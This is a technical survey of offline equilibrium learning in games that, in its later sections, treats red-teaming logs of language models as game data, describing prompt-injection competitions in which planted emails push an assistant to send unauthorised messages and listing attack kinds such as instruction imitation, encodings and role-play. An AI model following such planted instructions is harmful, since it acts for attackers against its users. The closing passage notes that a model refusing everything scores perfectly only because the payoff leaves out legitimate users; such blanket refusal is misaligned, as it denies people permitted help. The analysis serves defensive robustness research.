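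For example, let two actions have true payoffs of 0.50 and 0.55, and suppose their estimated payoffs are swapped. A learner that picks the action with the higher estimate loses 0.05. With η = 1 and a reference that uses both actions equally, the regularised learner uses the better action 48.75% of the time instead of the optimal 51.25%, and loses only 0.00125. With 100 times as many records, the errors are about a tenth as large, so the worst-case loss falls to about a tenth for the first learner and about a hundredth for the second.

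The comparison makes the regularised learner look better than it is, because the two losses measure different things. Even the exact regularised optimum uses the worse action almost half the time, which lowers the real payoff by 0.024, and the fast rate doesn't include this shortfall.

In a game, the opponent's policy also depends on the estimates, so errors could compound. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a one-step zero-sum game, the learned policies differ from the regularised equilibrium by at most 2η times the largest average payoff error when only one player departs from that equilibrium. Errors that matter only when both players depart cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner can therefore fit the payoffs by least squares and solve the estimated game, ignoring uncertainty. The squared error of the fit and the duality gap of the regularised game both shrink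 as 1/n.

### From one step to many, and from two players to many

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to games with H steps. Its method, ROSE (Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium), works backwards from the last step, as Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration does. At each step, ROSE fits a function to the recorded payoff plus the estimated value of the next state, then finds the regularised equilibrium of the fitted payoffs in each state.

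Solving every state exactly can take a lot of computation, so the practical version, SOS-MD (Sequential Offline Self-play Mirror Descent), uses T rounds of self-play instead. Both players start from their reference policies. In each round, each player works out the payoff of every action against the opponent's current policy, then moves part of the way towards its regularised best response. The last pair of policies converges without averaging across rounds, which many self-play methods require.

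*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* proposes GANE (General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium) for games with any number of players and any mix of interests. Like the one-step method of Zhang and colleagues, it fits the payoffs and solves the estimated regularised game. The proof can't use zero-sum cancellation, so it relies on the players' independence. A player's gain from changing policy is the value of its best response minus the value of its current policy. In the estimated equilibrium, the best response and the current policy are the same, so the payoff errors in the two values cancel to first order, leaving only squared errors.

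GANE needs an exact Nash equilibrium, which may be impractical to compute. GAMD (General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent) instead uses self-play to find a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this weaker kind of equilibrium, a shared signal may coordinate the players, and no player gains by committing to a different policy before seeing the signal. GAMD outputs an average over rounds, so the errors no longer cancel. Suppose both players choose action 1 in one round and action 2 in the next. The average contains only matching pairs, but a player who switches policy can also produce mismatched ones. The errors then come from different action pairs, which leaves a rate of 1/√n.

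The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on the size of the function class. C_eq is the coefficient for departures from the regularised equilibrium, which the learner doesn't know.

| Method | Games | Coverage | Bound on the regularised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One step, zero-sum | C_eq | (η + η³) · C_eq / n |
| ROSE | H steps, zero-sum | C_eq | (ηH⁵ + η³H⁹) · C_eq / n, under a condition on η |
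| SOS-MD | H steps, zero-sum | C_eq | As for ROSE, plus ηH⁴ / √T |
| GANE | One step, m players | C_ref | mη · e^(ηm) · C_ref / n |
| GAMD | One step, m players | C_ref | m · √( e^(ηm) · C_ref / n ) + mη / T |

Only the last two methods avoid the circularity objection, but their bounds include an exponential factor. GANE's proof needs only e^(η(m−1)), which the theorem rounds up. A similar factor appears in one-player theory. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* reports that learning from raw estimates of human preferences also works, with a factor exponential in η.

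### The condition on ROSE

ROSE's bound has no exponential factor, but it holds only if

η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²),

which is a rearrangement of the condition that Chen and colleagues state. Here α is the smallest positive probability that either reference gives to any action. The right-hand side is at most 1/4, so α must be at least 0.78. A reference that mixes two or more actions in some state has an α of at most 0.5, which makes log(1/α) at least 0.69.

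The condition therefore holds only if both reference policies are deterministic in every state. The penalty for any action the reference policy doesn't take is then infinite, so the learned policy has to equal the reference. As stated, the theorem doesn't establish a fast rate for any multi-step game in which the learned policy can differ from the reference.

The proof needs the condition because it compares how often the learned and equilibrium policies visit each situation, bounding the ratio at every step and multiplying the bounds together. The product can be as large as exp(4H²(η + log(1/α))), and the condition keeps it below e. Without the condition, a reference with α = 0.001 and η = 1 would give a factor of about 5 × 10¹³ in a one-step game. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* avoids this multiplication in one-player problems by bounding whole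 paths at once. A similar argument might repair the result for games, but for now the one-step bound of Zhang and colleagues is sounder support for the fast rate.

### An attacker who pays to attack

The regularised game also penalises the attacker. Suppose the reference attacker uses a damaging attack with probability 0.001, and that this attack gains 1 against an undefended target while all the others gain 0. The regularised attacker uses it with probability

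0.001 · e^η / (0.999 + 0.001 · e^η),

and its gain after paying the penalty is log(0.999 + 0.001 · e^η)/η.

| Attacker | Use of the damaging attack | Gain after penalty | e^(ηm) for two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised, η = 1 | 0.27% | 0.0017 | 7.4 |
| Regularised, η = 5 | 13% | 0.028 | 22,000 |
| Regularised, η = 10 | 96% | 0.31 | 485 million |
| Unrestricted | 100% | 1 | No guarantee |

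At η = 1, GANE's exponential factor is small, but the regularised game reflects almost none of the attack's damage. Raising η to 10 makes the attacker behave much more like a real one, but the factor grows to 485 million and the game still reflects less than a third of the damage.

To see what this does to the defender, suppose it can block the attack at a cost of 0.1 per round. It earns 0.9 whenever it blocks. When it doesn't, it earns 1 against ordinary attacks and 0 against the damaging one. The robust policy is always to block, and the value of the ordinary game is 0.9. Let the reference defender block half the time. The exact equilibria of the regularised game are then:

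| η | Defender blocks | Attacker uses the damaging attack | Regularised gap | Exploitability by an unrestricted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.17% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 52% | 11% | 0 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 95% | 13% | 0 | 0.045 |

The fast-rate methods approach these policies as the log grows. More records bring the regularised gap closer to zero, but with η = 1 the defender still loses 0.47 to an attacker who isn't penalised. Both penalties contribute to this loss, because the attack is too rare in the regularised game to make blocking worthwhile and the defender is penalised for moving away from its own reference.

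A weaker penalty brings the two kinds of exploitability together. If α_D and α_A are the smallest positive probabilities in the defender's and attacker's references, then against any attack that the reference attacker sometimes uses,

exploitability ≤ regularised exploitability + ( log(1/α_D) + log(1/α_A) ) / η.

This follows because a player who switches to a single action with reference probability p incurs a penalty of log(1/p)/η, and the penalty for mixing actions is at most log(1/α)/η. In the blocking example, the logarithms add up to 7.6, so reducing the extra term to 0.1 requires η to be about 76, which makes GANE's factor about 10⁶⁶.

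The bound of Zhang and colleagues grows only with η³, but it also loses its advantage when the goal is low ordinary exploitability. To reach an ordinary exploitability of ε this way, η has to grow as 1/ε. The number of records needed then grows as η³/ε, or 1/ε⁴, even if C_eq stays the same. For pessimistic methods, it grows only as 1/ε². Recent bounds on ordinary exploitability still shrink at the slower rate of 1/√n, including the one in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a pessimistic method for games with private information. The lower bound of Zhong and colleagues shows that no method can do better in the worst case.

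The regularised gap may be the right measure when the opponent exists only during training. Chen and colleagues have in mind one such use, training language models on human preferences. People may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no single score can rank the answers. Some methods therefore look for a model whose answers do well against those of any rival model, while keeping both models close to a trusted original. Limiting the rival in this way does no harm, because it doesn't exist outside training.

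A real attacker has no reason to stay close to the reference policy, but the fast rates bound only the gain of an attacker who is penalised for straying from it. Even the conversion above fails for attacks that the reference attacker never uses, because log(1/p) is infinite. The regularised game excludes these attacks, so a defender can have a regularised gap of zero and still suffer the maximum loss from one of them.

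## Logs with missing payoffs, private information or false records

The guarantees so far assume that every record shows the state, both players' actions and the true payoff, but many real logs don't. Driving records show what drivers did but not what they wanted, raters may say only which of two games went better, bidders keep their valuations private, and someone may have tampered with the data. Each of these problems changes what the log must cover.

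### Demonstrations without payoffs

In imitation learning, the learner sees which actions experts took in which states, but no payoffs. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which copies how often the experts chose each action in each state. For games, the theory usually assumes that the experts play an equilibrium pair.

Copying such a pair is enough in a one-step game. In longer games, copying fails in states that the experts never visited, and an opponent can choose to enter those states.

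Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) prove this with a three-state game in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*. Here is a version with simpler payoffs. The attacker's first move leads either to a quiet state, where every payoff is 0, or to a contested one. In the contested state, one of the defender's two actions earns 0.2 per step and the other loses 1 per step, whatever the attacker does. The expert defender knows which action earns 0.2, so the attacker would lose 0.2 per step there. The expert attacker therefore always moves to the quiet state, and the demonstrations never include the contested state.

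A learner that copies the demonstrations perfectly still has to guess in the contested state. If it plays the right action with probability p, it earns 0.2p − (1 − p) = 1.2p − 1 per step. The demonstrations would look the same if the two actions swapped roles, so p is at most 1/2 in one of those two games. In that game, the learner loses at least 0.4 per step to an attacker who enters the contested state. More demonstrations don't help, because none of them reaches that state.

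The expert attacker stayed away because of how the expert defender would have responded. The demonstrations show the attacker staying away but not the response that deterred it, so a defender trained to copy them can't learn from them how to respond to an attacker who isn't deterred. Freihaut and colleagues prove that, for any method that learns only from demonstrations, there is a game of H steps in which the expected duality gap is at least (H − 1)/60.

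*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem for a mediator that recommends actions to a group, such as an app that suggests routes to drivers. A learned mediator can match the expert's frequency of every state and joint action exactly, so players who all follow its advice do as well as they did under the expert. But one player's gain from ignoring the advice can still grow in proportion to H.

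*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) constructs a zero-sum game in which unlimited demonstrations still leave a gap of at least 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The gap remains even if the learner knows how actions lead to new states, knowledge it might use to steer play back to familiar ones.

The relevant coverage coefficient, C_max, compares how often states arise in the demonstrations with how often they arise when one player departs and the other plays its expert policy. The departures that count are best responses to any policy the learner might produce. Entering the contested state is a best response to a clueless defender but not to the expert, so a coefficient that considered only best responses to the experts would miss the problem. In the worst case, every method needs on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations for a gap of ε. Behaviour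 cloning needs at most about

H⁴ · S · A_max · C_max² / ε²,

where S is the number of states and A_max is the larger of the two players' action counts. Its dependence on ε is therefore the best possible.

Unlike the unilateral coefficient, C_max concerns only states, because the learner uses the experts' choices in place of the payoffs it would otherwise need to compare actions. But a log of only equilibrium play includes the other states only when chance or the experts' randomising leads to them.

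Even then, rare visits are a weak basis for copying. If the experts visit every state with probability at least β, Tang and colleagues bound the extra incentive to depart by a multiple of

δ · u · H / β,

where δ is the average copying error in the states the experts visit and u is the most that a single wrong step can cost if the experts then resume play. The learner can make a complete mess of a state that accounts for a thousandth of expert play while δ barely changes. Reweighting the demonstrations towards the states that departures reach removes the factor 1/β, but the learner has to play new games to find those states.

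*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) identifies an exception, which applies when each expert's policy is the best one whatever the others do. In that case, none of the n players can gain more than 2nδ/(1 − γ)² by switching policy. With two players, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, that limit is 0.4 on a scale where a player can earn up to 10. The bound holds because the best response to the learned policy is then the expert's own policy, which mostly stays in states that the logs cover. It is of little use against attackers who adapt, since their best attack depends on the defender's policy.

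Similarities between states can also help. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, replace C_max with a feature-based coefficient that is never larger. They tested behaviour cloning on a 72-state grid game. With two hand-built sets of features, it fitted the demonstrations perfectly but remained exploitable. With features from a neural network, its gap fell to zero. They note that finding such features is hard in general.

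They also tested Connect Four, where the first player can force a win. Both learners below played first and learned from a perfect solver. One copied the solver's games, and the other could also query the solver for its move in positions that an exploring opponent reached.

| Opponent | Win rate after copying | Win rate after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0% | 21% |
| Solver with the least noise | 0% | 32% |
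| Solver with medium noise | 21% | 81% |
| Solver with the most noise | 54% | 97% |

The copying learner had seen only flawless play, and it won barely half its games against the weakest opponent.

### Comparisons and totals

Some logs contain judgements about which of two games went better for a player. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability of preferring the first game

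1 / (1 + exp(−D)),

where D is the first game's total payoff minus the second's. A difference of 0.25 gives a 56% chance of preferring the better game. Only differences affect the judgements, so the log has to cover the right comparisons as well as the right situations.

Suppose that raters only ever compare games in which the defender took the same action. These two payoff tables then produce identical judgements:

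| | Game 1: b1 | Game 1: b2 | Game 2: b1 | Game 2: b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The log covers all four joint actions but contains no comparison between an outcome under a1 and an outcome under a2. In both games, b2 is better for the defender than b1, by 0.25 after a1 and by 0.75 after a2, but the robust choice is a1 in game 1 and a2 in game 2. A defender that plays a1 with probability p has an exploitability of 0.25(1 − p) in game 1 and 0.25p in game 2, so its exploitability is at least 0.125 in one of them.

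*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* therefore requires the log to cover situations well enough to learn which states follow, and the differences between the compared games to vary enough to infer the payoffs. When these conditions hold for an equilibrium and for any change of strategy by a single player, and no records are false, the error shrinks as 1/√m for m comparisons, the same rate as with recorded payoffs.

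In their work on preferences, Zhang and colleagues first fit payoffs to the comparisons and then apply pessimism. They train an imitation learner on the log to estimate how rare each situation is.

Other logs record only a player's total payoff. In a congestion game, players choose sets of facilities, such as roads or servers, and each facility's payoff depends on how many players use it. *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (2022) distinguishes between itemised and total feedback. A user who sees the payoff from each server has itemised feedback, while an advertiser who sees only its overall sales has total feedback. *Totoro+* (2026), which presents a system for training models across many devices, assumes total feedback because itemised information is rarely available in practice. Both papers study players who learn while playing, but the distinction also matters when learning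 from logs.

With itemised feedback, the learner needs only a few payoffs to check an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If one player deviates, each facility that player uses has either its equilibrium number of users or one more. For ten facilities, the learner therefore needs at most 20 payoffs, however many joint actions there are.

Totals can hide these payoffs. Suppose every record shows a player using facilities f and g together, for a total of 1. The payoffs could be 0.9 and 0.1 or the reverse, so the log doesn't show what the player would earn from f alone. On the uncertainty scale that Zhong and colleagues use for shared features, f has an uncertainty of 1/√(1 + n) after n itemised records. After n records of the total, it is

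√( 1/2 + 1/(2(1 + 2n)) ),

which never falls below 0.71.

The learner can sometimes work out what f earns without records of f alone. If f and g together earn 1, f and a third facility h earn 0.8, and g and h earn 0.6, then f must earn (1 + 0.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.6, provided that the number of users of each facility stays the same. When the log records only totals, it needs to contain combinations from which the learner can work out the payoff of a departure.

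### Private information

In auctions and negotiations, each player knows something the other doesn't. Liu and colleagues study one-step zero-sum games in which both players see a public context and each also has a private type, such as a valuation. A player's policy can depend only on the context and their own type.

Players can't influence the types, so the type probabilities cancel out of the coverage ratio. The ratio is then how often the policies choose a joint action divided by how often the logged players chose it in the same circumstances. Hiding the types changes the coefficient because it changes which policies form an equilibrium.

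For example, let an attacker have a left or a right target with equal probability. The defender earns 1 for watching the right door, 0 for watching the wrong one and 0.8 for watching both less closely. If it knows the target, it should watch that door. Otherwise a single door earns only 0.5 on average, so it should watch both. Now compare two logs in which the defender chose without knowing the target:

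| Share of log: both doors / left / right | Coverage ratio, target hidden | Coverage ratio, target known |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 1.1 | 20 |
| 10% / 45% / 45% | 10 | 2.2 |

These ratios are for the defender's equilibrium policy only. Hiding the target makes the first log much more useful and the second much less.

Liu and colleagues prove that the full unilateral coefficient can change in the same way. For every K ≥ 3, they construct a game with K types per player and a log for which the coefficient is 4K when types are hidden and 4K² when both players see everything. Under other logging policies, the coefficient can instead be larger when types are hidden, and the difference can be arbitrarily large in either direction.

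For a fixed defender policy, the coefficient is the same whether or not the opponent sees both types, even though an opponent who sees both has more ways to depart. The coefficient depends on a single worst situation, and an opponent can always play the action in that situation without knowing the defender's type.

This equality applies to coverage, not to the damage an attacker can do. Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the defender's policy exactly, but not against one who also learns the defender's type. A poker player who is safe against an opponent who knows their strategy could still lose heavily to one who also sees their cards.

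The log must record both players' types, even though each player sees only their own. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic for markets that a central platform runs. Suppose an attack leaves the defender with a payoff of 1 when a weak attacker uses it and 0 when a strong one does, and only weak attackers used it in the log. A learner without the types would see many records of an apparently harmless attack. If the log includes types, a pessimistic learner can tell that no strong attacker used the attack, and would assume the lowest possible payoff for that case.

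### False records

*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies ε-corruption, in which an adversary inspects the clean records and replaces a fraction ε of them with anything it likes before the learner sees the log. (Earlier, ε stood for the acceptable gap.) Honest mistakes, such as a grader's wrong verdicts in red-teaming, are a milder case of the same problem.

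A longer log reduces the error from random noise, but not the error from a fixed share of false records. Suppose an adversary can falsify a share ε = 2% of the records, and a defender chooses between a safe action that always earns 0.52 and a risky one that earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the risky action's true win rate is 50%, the adversary can raise it to 52% in the log by turning some losses into wins. If the true rate is 54%, the adversary can lower it to 52%. The two logs look the same at any length, because the adversary can always change 2% of the records. Whatever the defender does, it earns on average at least 0.01 less than the better action would in at least one of the two cases.

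Corrupted records do more damage when the adversary concentrates them on rare situations. If a log covers 100 joint actions equally, each has 1% of the records, so an adversary who controls 0.5% of the log can falsify half the records for any one joint action. If a log contains 1,000 attacks, at least one makes up no more than 0.1% of the records. An adversary who controls 0.1% of the log can delete all records of that attack, or falsify them so that the attack looks harmless but still appears to be covered.

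Nika and colleagues work with linear features and modify Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration, the method Zhong and colleagues used in the same setting. They replace ordinary regression with estimators that resist outliers and, when the log lacks full coverage, enlarge the bonus to allow for tampering. The table gives their bounds and those for corrupted preference data, omitting logarithms and the constants that measure coverage and noise. There are d features, H steps, K logged games, m comparisons and N players.

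| Records and coverage | Part that remains | Part that shrinks with more data |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs; full coverage after tampering | H²dε | H^(3/2) · a power of d / √K |
| Payoffs; unilateral coverage after tampering, only payoffs and next states false | H²dε | H²d^(3/2) / √K |
| Payoffs; unilateral coverage before tampering only | H²d^(3/2)√ε | H²d^(3/2) / √K |
| The same, if no feature vector is near zero | H²d³ε | H²d³ / √K |
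| Preferences; full coverage | HNε^(1−o(1)) | H²N · a power of d / √m |
| Preferences; unilateral coverage | H^(5/2)Nd^(3/4)√ε | H²N · a power of d / √m |

A term that scales as ε^(1 − o(1)) is almost proportional to ε. The bounds for preference data with unilateral coverage also include an optimisation error, which more computation can reduce.

Some error is unavoidable. Nika and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, there is a game and a corrupted log for which the duality gap is at least of order Hdε with a probability of at least one in four. In the example of 100 joint actions, d is 100 if each joint action has its own feature. Then ε = 0.5% gives dε = 0.5, which matches the share of a single joint action's records that the adversary can falsify.

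When few records are false, √ε is much larger than ε. For example, if ε is 0.01%, √ε is 1%. The √ε bound applies when the adversary can also falsify states and actions, because it can then destroy the clean log's coverage. The bound in the table's fourth row is again proportional to ε, but it has extra powers of d, so it is smaller than the third row's bound only when ε is below about 1/d³. With ten features, that threshold is one false record in a thousand.

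The two parts of the bound in the third row are equal when K = 1/ε. If 1% of the records are false, that is about 100 games, ignoring constants and logarithms. Logging more games after that can at most halve the bound.

When logs record preferences instead of payoffs, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* gets the same dependence on ε as the single-player theory. But its algorithms for finding a Nash equilibrium are too slow in practice. A faster algorithm keeps the √ε rate by finding a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, as GAMD does.

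Without full coverage, the learner must also know ε or an upper limit on it. Suppose a1 always earns 0.5, and 0.1% of the records show a2 earning 1. The log may be clean, making a2 the better action, or an adversary may have invented those records for an action that nobody played and that earns 0. A learner that does well on clean logs must eventually choose a2, so it loses 0.5 in the second case. Nika and colleagues derive a result of this kind from the single-player theory for every positive ε up to one half.

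With full coverage, Nika and colleagues' error bound is proportional to ε/κ, where κ measures how well the log covers its least-covered direction. The bound is uninformative once ε is close to κ. They state in one remark that the method can be run without knowing ε, but later that the estimator it relies on requires ε. The learner can estimate κ from the log but needs another source for the limit on ε.

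## Reading a red-teaming log as data from a game

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes it as probing a language model for harmful outputs, manually or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. Developers can reuse the log of these attacks to train or test later models. A fixed attack set is a collection of attacks that is gathered once and reused without being updated.

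A developer who trains on a fixed attack set faces much the same problem as the learner in the previous sections, who has a log of past play and must prepare for opponents who play differently. The theory applies only to the extent that red-teaming resembles a Markov game.

### Translating red-teaming into a game

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a simple version of the game with one exchange. The attacker writes a prompt and the defender, a language model, responds. A reward model, a separate model trained to rate responses, scores the exchange. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The defender tries to maximise the score and the attacker tries to minimise it.

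Longer attacks need a richer state. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) defines the state as the attacker's goal plus the conversation so far. The defender doesn't see the goal, so it is private information.

| In the game | In red-teaming |
|---|---|
| State | The attacker's goal, the system's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the model has read |
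| Attacker's action | The next message, or a text planted where the model will read it |
| Defender's action | The model's response, including any use of tools |
| Payoff | A grade for safety, and sometimes also for helpfulness |
| Defender's policy | The trained model, which gives each possible response a probability |

The model reads the attack before responding, so the players move in turn. Cui and Du's impossibility result covers such games too.

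Because the payoff is an average over the model's random responses, it can hide failures. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium defender's average score is at least 0 for every prompt. A model that scored 1 on 60% of its responses and −1 on the rest would meet that condition. *MAGIC* (2026) makes this criticism and proves the stronger result that, in a version of the game with sequential moves, every response the equilibrium defender can give is safe.

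The attacker's actions are the hardest part to translate into a game. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK* that a text of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take about 10²⁵⁰ forms. The unilateral coefficient is at least as large as the number of attacks, so no log could contain enough data for a payoff table with a column for every text. Each column has to stand for a kind of attack, such as texts that imitate a system instruction or hide their content in an unusual encoding. Theorems about payoff tables then apply only to the extent that attacks of the same kind have similar effects.

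### What the datasets record

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers. Each attack was a conversation between a worker and a model, usually one to four turns long. At every turn, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers also trained a preference model on the workers' choices and used it to score the responses. Each record holds the transcript, the rating, the score, and the size and type of the model attacked.

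The attacks in this log are spread very unevenly across models and workers. The researchers tested twelve models, but 17,739 of the attacks (46%) targeted one of them. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

Much of the newer data comes from competitions, which NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes as events where participants compete to develop new attacks on AI models and their defences. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released the data from one with 839 participants. Each participant sent a simulated email assistant an email designed to make it send an unauthorised message. They used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the model should treat only as data.

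The log has 461,640 submissions, including 208,095 distinct prompts. Each record identifies the model, its defences, the team, the time and which stages of the attack succeeded. A program graded submissions by checking whether the assistant had sent the right content to the right address. In the first phase, less than 1% of submissions passed every stage.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of targets. Its competition drew 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. A program checked for the harmful action in most scenarios, and a language model usually judged whether the final response concealed it.

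Only 95 of these attacks are public. All of them worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and failed on every closed-source model in the study. Replaying them on those closed models would provide little evidence about robustness, because the researchers selected attacks that the models already resisted.

Benchmarks built from competitions often keep only successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a set of 4,700 selected attacks that its creators planned to keep private. Success rates on such sets are higher than in the competitions that produced them because the failed attempts were left out.

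*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, presents a dataset that stores tasks and programs for grading the responses but leaves a blank where the attack goes. During training, an attacker model fills the blank by repeatedly testing messages on the current defender. This setup is closer to a simulator than to a log, and the results in the previous sections don't restrict it in the same way.

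### The argument against relying on a fixed attack set

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. A robust model does well against every attack available to its attackers. | Definition |
| 2. Guaranteeing robustness requires a lower limit on the model's payoff against each of those attacks. | Follows from step 1 |
| 3. The log contains attacks on older models. | Fact about the data |
| 4. Attackers choose attacks that suit the model and defences they face. | Empirical claim |
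| 5. The log may therefore lack attacks that matter for a new model. | Follows from steps 3 and 4 |
| 6. If an attack is missing and nothing else limits its effect, no learning method can guarantee a robust policy. | Theorem about payoff tables |
| 7. The same is true of language models and kinds of attack. | Analogy |

The conclusion is that a fixed attack set need not cover what matters, which is weaker than saying that it never does.

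Abdelnabi and colleagues' competition provides some evidence for step 4. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. The original text classifier detected 60% of the first-phase attacks that triggered the email tool, and only 42.5% of the second-phase ones. But a detector that reads Phi-3's internal activations did better in the second phase, catching 90% compared with 76% in the first. The organisers changed several defences at once, so it is impossible to tell from the data which change caused which adaptation.

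Damianakis and Psounis compared a sample of these attacks with templates from other public datasets. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the competition sample but in only 5.4% of the other templates. If we treat the two collections as distributions, the coverage ratio for some obfuscated attack must be at least 69/5.4, or about 13. They also found that attacks built around a fictional scenario or role made up 4% of the competition sample but did not appear in four common agent benchmarks. For those attacks, the ratio is infinite. These figures show which attacks people tried but don't measure which ones worked.

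Dziemian and colleagues showed more directly how a log can mislead by trying the attacks that succeeded on each model against the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a log of those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score. But participants who attacked Opus directly succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that worked on Opus succeeded against the other models at rates of 44% to 81%. A log of attacks on a strong model may therefore be more useful than a longer log of attacks on a weak one.

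### Replaying prompts and conversations

A developer can replay a recorded single-message attack against a new model and grade the response, an advantage over the learner in the theory, who can't obtain new payoffs. Replay can fill in any defender's row for the recorded attacks, but it can't add a column for an attack that nobody recorded.

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on models that hadn't been part of the competition. The success rate was 58% on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting. Such tests require the original setup and a grader that works on new responses. A crowdworker's rating of an old conversation doesn't apply to a new one, but a program or preference model can grade both.

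One replay isn't enough to tell whether an attack works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. If an attack works half the time, a single replay will fail half the time, but ten replays will all fail only once in 1,024 cases.

Conversations are harder to replay because the attacker's next message depends on the model's last response. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, uses this dependence to distinguish interactive tests from static ones.

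Suppose an old model always refused a certain opening question, after which attackers changed the subject. A new model answers the question. In a replay, the recorded second message still changes the subject, so the conversation ends harmlessly. A real attacker would follow up on the answer, but the log contains no such follow-up because the old model never answered. The new model has reached a state that has zero probability in the log, and collecting more conversations with the old model would not help.

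There are two common ways to replay a conversation with a new model. One is to send the recorded user messages one by one, but later messages may stop making sense if the new model's replies differ from the old model's. The other is to supply the whole old conversation, including the old model's replies, and grade only the new model's response to the last message. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, uses the second method to keep the conversation coherent, but this may put the new model in a situation that its own replies would never have led to.

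*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in ordinary conversations with a simulated user. It selected scenarios that one model passed and another failed, then gave each model the other's recorded conversation.

| What the model received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Changes when a model reused its own conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
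| The user's messages only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| The whole conversation before the final response | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0% |

The problem was not visible in average scores. In a separate comparison, the pass rate was 35.0% with replayed user messages and 36.5% with a user who reacted to the model. A replay can therefore give a reasonable average even when its results for particular models depend heavily on whose conversation it uses. The effect could be larger for attacks, since an attacker has a stronger reason to adapt than an ordinary user does.

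Replay is still useful for isolating causes. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses it to measure how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, with the user's messages held fixed. It explicitly excludes the effects of the user adapting, which matter most when the user is an attacker. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that methods that interact with the target model had the highest success rates at finding failures, averaging 45%, 19% and 77% on three tasks. But one set of static test cases had a success rate close to zero on newer models within a year of its release.

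### A payoff table with an unseen attack

Suppose a developer can choose among three models and has a log with two kinds of attack. The developer has replayed both enough times to know how often each model resists them. A third kind of attack exists, but the log has no example of it.

| | Direct request | Role-play | Unrecorded attack | Worst recorded result | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
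| Model A | 0.95 | 0.90 | ? | 0.90 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.85 | ? | 0.80 | 0 |
| Model C, without safety training | 0.10 | 0.05 | ? | 0.05 | 0 |

A pessimistic learner assigns the unrecorded attack the lowest possible payoff, 0, whichever model faces it. Every model then has a guaranteed result of 0, and so does any random mixture of them. Pessimism therefore gives no basis for choosing model A over model C. It shows only that the exploitability of each is at most 0.90, the gap between the value of the game when every missing payoff is 1 and the value when every one is 0.

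Other learning rules can't solve the problem either. Suppose the missing payoffs are 0 for A, 0.80 for B and 0 for C. Model B is then the most robust choice, with a worst result of 0.80. If the missing payoffs for A and B are swapped, A is the most robust choice, also with a worst result of 0.80. The log is the same in both cases, so the argument for Cui and Du's missing cell applies here too. Whatever rule a learner uses, in one of the two cases it falls at least 0.40 short of what it could have secured.

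The developer can still break the tie by choosing A, the model with the best recorded results. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, and it makes sense if models that resist known attacks also tend to resist unknown ones. But this is an assumption about the missing column, and the developer can't confirm it from the log.

### Refusal as the safe action

Suppose the developer can also deploy a model that refuses every request, and that a refusal is never harmful. This model resists every attack, including the unrecorded one, so its guaranteed result is 1 and a pessimistic learner selects it. This is also the correct choice under the payoff in the table, since the model has zero exploitability, but that payoff leaves out legitimate users.

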